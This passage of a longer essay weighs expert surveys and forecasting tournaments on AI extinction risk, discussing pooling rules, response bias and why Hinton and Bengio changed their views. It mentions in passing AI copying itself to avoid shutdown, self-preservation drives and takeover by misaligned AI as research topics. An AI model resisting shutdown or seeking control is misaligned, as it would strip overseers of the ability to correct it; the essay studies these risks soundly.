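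The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to demonstrations, such as METR or a similar organisation finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. The Institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer, but it expected one of the best to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. A modest person who waits for these groups to agree will probably be waiting until long after 2030.

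### Who has forecast AI better

Goldman's favourite test is difficult to apply to extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that good forecasting research depends on defining an event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting, which is of little use when the event is human extinction. The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts on distant questions, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which people earned points by predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say.

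People who scored well on this measure tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 per cent. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better at predicting the experts' answers. A high score therefore shows knowledge of other people's opinions, which may have little to do with knowledge of AI, so these results may not mean that better judges of AI risk worry less.

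Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI achieved, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

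This is a reason to trust the experts more about the progress claim, but it is weaker than it looks. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. For example, the median specialist predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, and that expectation happened to be correct for AI.

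More importantly, the Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the questions whose answers are now known and beliefs about long-term risk. Nor do all forecasters with strong records give low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not cause extinction, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference from 0.38 per cent.

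Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how participants rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If most of the panel ever agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster now expects this to happen by 2047 and the median expert by 2050.

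Superforecasters who have revised their view of AI progress should probably revise their estimate of the risk too. After the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey gave a median estimate of 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1 per cent. The definitions differ a little between the surveys, but someone who now thinks artificial general intelligence is likely by 2070 has less reason to keep the lower estimate. A modest person who quotes 0.38 per cent today is deferring to what superforecasters believed before seeing most of the progress that surprised them.

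The 2026 panel's estimates also depend on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow. It was 10 per cent if progress was rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So even readers who trust this panel completely need a view about progress, which the panel's members have underestimated before.

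Smaller disasters will provide evidence sooner. The same panel estimated the chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, so superforecasters are not generally less worried about AI. They differ from safety researchers mainly on how bad things could get. If events of this size come much earlier or later than both groups expect, outsiders will have some reason to change how much they trust both groups, though an accident that kills 50 people is very different from one that kills everyone.

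People could now defer to AI systems too. The Institute combines the forecasts of four leading models, and in September 2026 their median estimate for an AI catastrophe of the larger size was 12.3 per cent by 2100, more than twice the expert panel's. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. Extinction is among the least traditional forecasting questions. The models have also learned from text in which people argue about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent of the human ones.

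### Who knows the systems and who knows the arguments

Goldman's advice to look at qualifications seems to favour machine-learning researchers, but people can build AI systems without knowing the arguments about their dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew ideas from both subjects. One was instrumental convergence, the name for the idea in *AGI Ruin* that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

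The people who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least worried. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the subject. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

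But his evidence for that is thin. About 10 per cent of the 1,090 people he emailed responded, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Only about 9 per cent of respondents, at most ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The link between knowledge and worry was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

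People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Forty-three per cent of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory, but that does not show that they did not understand how to train a model. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. Seventy-seven per cent, including many who did not know the vocabulary, thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

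Still, the survey supports the limited conclusion that many machine-learning researchers have not studied the argument an outsider would want them to assess. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning. Safety researchers who build and test models know both subjects, but a list of "safety leaders" also includes people who work on policy or run organisations. Superforecasters may start out knowing neither subject, though those in the tournament and the later debate had to learn something about the arguments.

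### How much agreement and interest should count

Like Lewis, Goldman warns against counting copied opinions as independent. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk is an extreme example. Kestin and Soares report that its median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent, but all 89 people had just heard the same speaker and the same debate.

Safety researchers read one another's work, attend the same meetings and often share funders. Some of the Summit's attendees had read essays recommended by the organisers before they filled in the survey. Superforecasters are also a small community. Machine-learning researchers are a larger and more varied group, so their errors may be more independent, but people who have barely considered a question can all miss the same thing even when they guess independently.

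Every group also has possible reasons for bias. A safety researcher's career and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real, and someone who builds AI would rather not believe that the work could kill everyone. Superforecasters have the least at stake, and one reader of the 2023 debate argued that this made their refusal to change their estimates especially informative, since they would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3 per cent. That is a fair point, although people who pride themselves on accuracy may be reluctant to endorse a prediction that sounds like science fiction.

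### Belief before study

The hardest problem in choosing a group is that people often study AI risk because they already believe in it, so experts' worry may reflect who entered the field rather than what they learned there. But people who have not studied it have not weighed the arguments, which may be the only reason they are not worried.

Self-selection could produce a gap as large as the one in the surveys even if nobody learned anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 researchers start with a credence of 30 per cent and the other 900 start with 2 per cent. Half of the worried group go into AI safety, along with one in a hundred of the rest. The field then has 59 members with an average credence of about 26 per cent, while the average for all 1,000 researchers is less than 5 per cent. An outsider who surveyed the 59 might think that studying the danger had made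 them worried, when they were just as worried before they started.

Field's result could arise in the same way. People who find the first argument they hear unconvincing have little reason to learn the vocabulary, so people who don't know it would be less worried even if the arguments were bad. But people who had learned the arguments would also be more worried if the arguments were good, so the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

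An outsider should look for people who studied the arguments for reasons other than worry. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament come close, because the organisers chose them for past accuracy and gave them incentives to take part. They remained far less worried than the specialists, though AI was only one of several subjects they had to consider. The sceptics in the 2023 debate spent much longer on AI and barely changed their views. This is the best evidence that the arguments do not persuade every capable person who takes the time to understand them.

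The Institute chose participants for the 2023 debate who already disagreed strongly, so the debate tested whether committed people would change their minds. It is not evidence that most open-minded people would stay sceptical. The concerned experts also heard the best sceptical arguments and stayed at 20 per cent, which counts equally against the idea that the sceptics have a decisive reply. Individual conversions, such as Holden Karnofsky's after years of looking into the danger, do not settle the matter either, because people who looked into it and lost interest are less likely to write about it.

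Field did include a small, more suitable experiment. He randomly gave respondents one of four short passages, among them a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction, then asked about their beliefs again. Worry increased slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so only about twenty can have read each passage, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for months of study. A much better test would be to pay randomly chosen machine-learning researchers to study both sides for several months, and to record their estimates before and after. If their estimates moved towards those of the safety researchers, self-selection could not explain the change.

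Until somebody does that, a modest person can reduce the problem by deferring to different groups on different parts of the question. Forecasting panels and machine-learning researchers are reasonable guides to how soon AI will reach a given level, after correcting for their habit of underestimating progress. Safety researchers know most about how training can go wrong. None of these groups has special authority on whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. Some tournament forecasters doubted that it could, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. People who study pandemics, food supplies and infrastructure could judge this better. The problem remains for alignment itself, because hardly anyone has studied it in depth without first being worried about it.

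### What depends on the choice

Choosing the wrong group would matter less for some decisions than for others. Even at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the $100 million research programme in the earlier hypothetical example would save about 30,000 lives, more than the 20,000 it needed to be worthwhile. The tournament's participants reached a similar conclusion. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts each divided money and researchers among several dangers in three exercises, before and after the tournament. AI got the largest share all but once, when superforecasters put nuclear war first.

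Support for the long pause in the same example, which was worthwhile only above 5 per cent, does depend on which experts a person follows. Someone who deferred to the safety leaders would support it, while someone who deferred to the superforecasters would oppose it. Even a modest person therefore has to judge whom to trust when making a decision of that size.

The choice of group also matters less for the claim that doom is likely than for the claim that the risk is serious. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction are too low to count as a serious risk as people usually define it, while most of the other medians are high enough. But no group in the table has a median above 30 per cent, so a person who deferred to any of them would reject the claim that doom is likely.

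## Turning survey answers into a single probability

A modest person who decides to follow machine-learning researchers still has no single number to adopt, because those researchers disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar at 0 per cent and others at 50. Journalists reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, gives 14.4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the choice between the median and the mean, which were 5 and 14.4 per cent for one group of 655 respondents.

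### What the researchers were answering

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them took part in October 2023, a response rate of 15 per cent. They told people in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. They paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work, because a trial had shown that payment made people much more likely to reply.

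The team randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions, both to keep the survey short and to test the effect of wording. Three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or deadline, and each respondent saw only one.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
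|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In a separate question, the team asked all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5 per cent.

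The median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe because people lost control of it was twice the median for AI causing a catastrophe in any way, including deliberate misuse. As a group, these answers are inconsistent, because the broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The 2022 survey had produced the same pair of medians, so this was probably not an accident of who saw which question. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong may have made disaster easier to imagine.

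### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer was 5 per cent, so someone who thinks catastrophe impossible is only 5 points below it, while someone who answers 80 per cent is 75 points above it. A few high answers therefore raise the mean a lot. On the question about AI advances with no deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19 per cent or more.

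Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. Their mean is 17.2 per cent and their median is 5. Forecasters often use a third summary, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event does not happen, so 20 per cent becomes 0.25. They multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, about 0.046, and convert it back into a probability of 4.4 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is why it is also called logarithmic pooling.

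The three summaries respond very differently when one expert has a change of mind.

| | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes 0.0001% | Highest answer becomes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The long pause in the earlier example broke even at a risk of 5 per cent. Three people could defer to the same experts and still disagree about it. Someone who took the mean of the original five answers would support the pause, someone who took the geometric mean of odds would oppose it, and someone who took the median would find that it exactly broke even.

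### When each method is right

Statisticians have studied how to combine opinions since at least 1961. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the correct formula depends on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related. The mean is correct when one of several alternative accounts applies and nobody knows which. An outsider choosing between experts is often in roughly that position. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with an example in which two experts say 1 per cent and 10 per cent, and a layperson has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 3.2 per cent.

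The arithmetic mean is also safer when a mistake would be deadly. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge an even chance of collapsing under the next car, and another puts the chance at one in a trillion. A driver who cannot tell which engineer is competent should stay off the bridge, and the arithmetic mean of about one in four supports that choice. The geometric mean of odds is about one in a million, a risk most drivers would accept.

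The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when every expert has the same evidence and slightly misjudges its strength. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes it as averaging the experts' evidence. An expert who says 0.0001 per cent claims to have far stronger evidence of safety than one who says 0.1 per cent, but the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is almost the same whichever figure the expert gives. That is a defect if the expert knows something that the others do not.

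However, there is reason to doubt that such experts know so much. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a tiny probability is suspect when the argument behind it has a much larger chance of being wrong. Suppose an expert's argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.0001 per cent, but the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 5 per cent. The expert should then give an estimate of about 0.05 per cent, 500 times higher. Without this correction, the most overconfident sceptic's estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds.

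Someone who uses the median assumes that the middle of the group is a better guide than either end. The median limits the influence of careless or fanatical answers, but it is the same whether the top two experts say 20 and 60 per cent or 90 and 99. A compromise is the trimmed pool that *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes, in which analysts drop some forecasts and average the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five invented answers gives a mean of 8.7 per cent.

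None of these rules is right if the experts have independent evidence. Two people who both say 5 per cent may then need to settle on a different figure when they combine what they know. If each started from even odds and found separate evidence against catastrophe, their combined evidence brings the probability down to about 0.3 per cent. If each started from 1 per cent and found separate evidence for catastrophe, the combined figure is about 22 per cent. AI researchers share much of their evidence, so the correction is probably far smaller, but calculating it would also require their starting probabilities, which nobody asked them for.

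Success in ordinary forecasting does not settle the choice either. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which analysts improved their scores by averaging the logarithms of the odds and then moving the result further from 50 per cent. A moderate adjustment of this kind would turn the 4.4 per cent in the example into about 1 per cent. The analysts could learn how large an adjustment to make because they knew which events had happened, and nobody can do that for extinction.

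The choice of rule can matter even more with real forecasts than in the invented example. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI extinction into yearly risks. The mean was about 22 times the geometric mean. He had to leave out seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The forecasts differed from each other far more than the results of the two rules did, and an estimate near the top of the range was almost 500,000 times as high as one near the bottom.

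Some respondents to the AI Impacts survey also answered 0 per cent, so analysts cannot use the geometric mean of odds without first changing those answers. They can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends largely on the number they choose. If the lowest of the five invented answers were zero, replacing it with 0.1 per cent would give a result of 4.4 per cent, and replacing it with 0.01 per cent would give 2.8 per cent.

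Adamczewski (2024) faced the same problem in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reanalyses the survey's forecasts of when AI would be able to do all human work. He chose the median, with very low confidence that it was better than the mean. He was much more confident that reports of the survey should show how widely the experts disagreed, and this advice applies equally to the extinction questions.

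### Who replied

The researchers who replied may be more worried than those who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that few people could have chosen to take part because of their views on extinction, since the invitation did not mention risk. Few dropped out when they reached the subject. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw an opinion question answered it. Safety researchers were probably keener to reply, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given that subject little or no thought, the median answer was still 5 per cent.

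That is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about people who did not take part because they found the subject silly or harmful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part, partly because many seemed to come from the perspective of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer such emails from strangers. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. She was probably right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average. Mitchell also objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

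Even very strong bias in who replied would leave a mean of a few per cent, provided that respondents meant the numbers they gave. The 15 per cent of researchers who replied gave a mean answer of 16.2 per cent. If the rest would all have answered 0 per cent, the median for everyone the team contacted would be zero, but the mean would still be about 2.4 per cent. If the rest would have averaged 3 per cent, the overall mean would be about 5 per cent.

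Some critics were suspicious of the survey's funders, who included Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to paying participants so that researchers unconcerned about AI risk would respond too. The funders' interests are a reason to check the methods, and the checks on dropouts and uninterested respondents are more informative than assurances of good faith.

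### Extinction, disempowerment and vague scenarios

Headlines about a 5 per cent chance of extinction misreport the question, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two, and that some evidence suggests the share for extinction is low. The combined question is useful for estimating AI existential risk, but not for calculating deaths. If only a fifth of the median respondent's 5 per cent was for extinction, that would be a 1 per cent chance, and the long pause in the earlier example would cause more deaths than it prevented.

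Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that human-level AI would be built, which not every researcher expects. He was right about the question that offered five outcomes for humanity. The three questions in the table did not include that assumption, so a respondent who thought such AI impossible could answer zero. The median answers to those three were the same or higher, which suggests that the assumption did not create the concern.

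Tim van Erven, the researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. A probability can reasonably cover many routes to the same outcome, just as someone can estimate the chance of a war without knowing who will start it. But the missing details explain some of the spread in the answers. One respondent may have imagined a slightly better chatbot and another a machine that could run the world's economy, and they might have agreed if asked about each system separately.

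### Does 5 per cent mean 5 per cent?

A more serious worry is that people who write "5 per cent" may mean something far smaller. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. In a follow-up, they showed graduates from the same sample some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which made the AI figure 600,000 times lower than before.

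Grace doubts that AI researchers made this kind of error. Someone who really guessed 0.0001 per cent and wanted to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or more, and it would be strange if all those answers stood for tiny numbers. She adds that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent. If exposure to other unlikely events sharply lowered people's estimates, one would expect those people to be less worried.

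The experiment weakens her point about whole numbers, because the graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5 per cent and fell sharply when the format changed. Her point about people who had thought more is stronger, though they may have thought more about AI because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers' quantitative training might protect them from the effect, but did not test their own respondents with the one-in-X format.

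The low answers may not be the true ones either. The follow-up both changed the format and supplied examples, and a list that includes lightning deaths may pull answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 pulls them up. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that percentages are awkward for risks below 1 per cent, but also that people misread "1 in X" figures, sometimes taking a bigger X to mean a bigger risk. Some graduates may have made that mistake.

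AI researchers' forecasts depend on wording in other ways. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they named future years and asked for probabilities, the 50 per cent date was 34 years away. The two questions should have given the same result. Wording could probably shift researchers' answers about extinction too, since it shifted their forecasts by 17 years on a subject close to their own work.

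A reader who takes the one-in-X experiment seriously can discount the survey results without dividing them by 600,000. If the reader thinks it equally likely that the percentages are about right and that they are an illusion, with the real risk close to zero, the reader should halve the median to about 2.5 per cent and the mean to about 8 per cent. To get from the median to below 1 per cent, the reader would have to be more than 80 per cent confident that the answers were an illusion.

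### Opinions that already contain other opinions

The survey did not ask respondents whether they were giving the own-view credences that Gregory Lewis asks for or had already taken other people's opinions into account. It took place five months after the 2023 statement on extinction, and the invitation linked to earlier surveys, so some respondents may have adjusted their answers to what they knew of their colleagues' views.

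How much this matters depends on whom they adjusted towards. If the five invented experts each moved halfway towards the group's mean, the mean would stay at 17.2 per cent, because the high answers would fall by as much as the low ones rose. The median would rise from 5 to 11 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds from 4.4 to 15. If instead all five moved a quarter of the way towards a celebrated scientist who said 50 per cent, the mean would rise to about 25 per cent. An outsider who averaged their answers would unknowingly give that scientist a quarter of the total weight.

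The spread of the answers suggests that most respondents had adjusted little, because people who fully deferred to the same group would all give the same answer. Many may not have known how much they disagreed with their colleagues. Only 10 per cent thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about when human-level AI would arrive. Yet in Adamczewski's analysis, among those who gave a year by which they thought the chance was 50 per cent, the middle 70 per cent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. The tournament also gives some reason to think that people mostly report their own views, since Karger and colleagues found that months of debate barely changed either side's views.

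Many respondents may have had no settled probability before they saw the question. Someone who has never thought about extinction by AI can still type a number, and 5 per cent is a natural way to write "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, but a group's median can be steady even if each member would give a different answer a week later. Asking the same people again after a month would show how steady their individual answers are.

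If the numbers are that loose, a modest person should treat them as evidence of respondents' attitudes. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace agrees that their answers are rough estimates. She thinks they are valuable mainly because people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried. The survey refutes that assumption even if no respondent could justify answering 5 per cent rather than 2 or 10. It is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether the risk is above a particular threshold.

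### From the survey to a range

A modest reader can still turn the answers into a usable estimate by making each choice openly. The first choice is which survey question to use. The version about future AI advances with no deadline best matches AI existential risk as a whole. The reader then chooses how to pool the answers. The mean is better for decisions whose value rises in proportion to the risk, while the median better describes what a typical researcher said. A cautious reader can give a range, using the median for the low end and the mean for the high end.

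The reader next adjusts for the wording of the question. For a low estimate, the reader can halve the figure to allow for an even chance that the percentages are an illusion, and for a high one, use the version of the question about losing control of AI, which produced the highest mean. Finally, the reader decides how much weight to give other groups. In the table below, the low estimate gives half the weight to superforecasters, whose median was 0.38 per cent, and the high estimate gives half to the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, whose mean was 34 per cent.

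| Choice | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | 5% | 16.2% |
| Allowance for wording | 2.5% | 19.4% |
| Weight for other groups | 1.4% | 27% |

The result is a range from about 1 to 27 per cent. Someone who needs one number could give half the weight to the machine-learning researchers' median and a quarter each to the medians of the superforecasters and the safety leaders, which gives about 9 per cent. The low end is probably too low for AI existential risk as a whole because the superforecasters' figure covers only extinction, and the high end may be too high because the safety leaders' figure covers every cause. The range also reflects one set of reasonable choices, and a reader who trusted only superforecasters or only safety leaders would get a number outside it.

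The range is wide but still useful. Every figure in it is far too low to support the claim that doom is likely, but most of the range is high enough to call the risk serious. If the catastrophe is extinction, the research programme in the earlier example is worthwhile across the whole range, while the long pause is worthwhile only in the upper part.

AI Impacts could narrow the range cheaply by asking half of its next respondents for percentages and the other half for a one-in-X figure, with examples of both likely and unlikely events. If the two halves gave similar answers, the reader could drop the allowance for illusion, and the low end would rise to about 2.7 per cent. If the answers differed by a factor of thousands, the 5 per cent median would no longer be a good reason to accept the serious-risk claim.

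## Whether expert opinion changed in 2023 or only became public

In 2016 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. The median was also 5 per cent in 2022 and in October 2023, five months after hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. Judging by these answers, AI researchers as a group did not become more worried in 2023, when the most famous of them publicly warned of the danger.

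A modest person who read the 2016 survey had reason to accept the serious-risk claim seven years before the public warnings. People who kept citing expert opinion against the risk after 2016 were relying on researchers' public statements, which were a poor guide to their anonymous survey answers.

### What moved and what stayed still

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
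| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | About 2137 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Share wanting "much more" priority for safety research | Under a sixth | About a third | About a third |

The questions were nearly identical in each survey, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool made no notable difference to opinion.

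The expected dates changed most. The forecast for machines that can do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. The forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier in those fourteen months. Adamczewski showed that these dates depend partly on how analysts fit curves to the answers, but the shift is too large to be an artifact of the method. Half the respondents were asked a version of the question that tends to produce later dates, and even they put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

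Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 specific tasks across the two surveys. Researchers now expected 21 of them earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their forecasts could not move much earlier. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the 13-year shift came from a general feeling that AI was speeding up rather than a new estimate of what it could do.

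Support for safety research grew before the forecast dates changed. AI Impacts reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the share of researchers who wanted society to give it much more priority more than doubled between 2016 and 2022, then stayed about the same. The 2022 survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so neither the chatbot nor the open letters caused the increase.

### Whether the steady median hides a change

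A median of 5 per cent can stay the same while many people change their minds, because respondents favour round numbers. Suppose 40 respondents in a hundred answer below 5 per cent, 20 answer exactly 5, and 40 answer above it. Nine people could then move from the bottom group to the top without changing the median. But that would normally raise the mean, and the mean fell. Such a rise in worry could have happened only if the most pessimistic answers also became less extreme.

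The same answer can also reflect different states of mind. A researcher who wrote 5 per cent in 2016 without much thought might have written it again in 2023 after months of worry, and the survey would have recorded no change. The survey can therefore miss changes in how firmly researchers hold their views, even when it correctly records that their estimates stayed the same.

One reader of the 2023 results doubted the whole survey because only 15 per cent of those invited took part, when leading medical journals ask for at least 60 per cent. The reader had also talked to a computer science professor who thought the results exaggerated how worried colleagues were. Another commenter replied that about 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similar outcome. Even if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply as the rest, which the commenter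 found implausible, the true share would still be about 20 per cent. The commenter added that a low response rate does less harm to comparisons over time. If the same kinds of people ignore the invitation every year, the trend can be right even if the level is wrong. The publicity of 2023 might have made worried researchers keener to reply than before, but that would have raised the estimates, which did not rise.

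### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. He explained why in an interview with MIT Technology Review the same week. He had spent decades trying to make neural networks more like brains because he assumed this would improve them. But large language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, he said, and GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so he now suspected that its way of learning was better than the brain's. He added that many copies of a model could learn separately and instantly share what they learned, which people cannot do.

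Hinton was worried about control well before 2023. In 2015 the New Yorker described a meeting where he told Nick Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about the result. He expected governments to use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether anyone could control such a machine, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. So most of what changed for him in 2023 was when he expected human-level AI to arrive. A modest person should treat his change of mind mainly as evidence for the progress claim, since he already found the rest of the argument plausible when he thought the danger was half a century away.

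Yoshua Bengio also came to expect human-level AI sooner. He told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers used to think it was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within years or decades. He described a second change in a 2025 talk, where he said that he should have seen the danger much earlier and had not paid it much attention until ChatGPT appeared. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they are proud of might do great harm.

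Bengio's earlier lack of concern was therefore like that which Holden Karnofsky had found among AI researchers a decade before. Bengio had not examined the argument and rejected it, so anyone who deferred to him in 2015 was deferring to an opinion he had hardly formed. His account of why he changed his mind also calls for caution, because people often simplify their reasons afterwards, and a dramatic new technology makes a better story than a slow loss of confidence.

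### New evidence

Language models surprised people who had worked on neural networks throughout their careers, and outsiders can learn from that surprise. Anyone could use ChatGPT in 2023, but few could tell whether its fluency was a trick or a sign of more general ability. When people with Hinton's experience revise their forecasts by decades, a modest person should revise theirs too.

AI progress continued to surprise experts. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 after ten years in AI, wrote in the statement's published comments that progress had surprised her every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction have not corrected enough. An outsider who relies on their forecasts can correct for this by expecting advances in AI somewhat sooner than they do.

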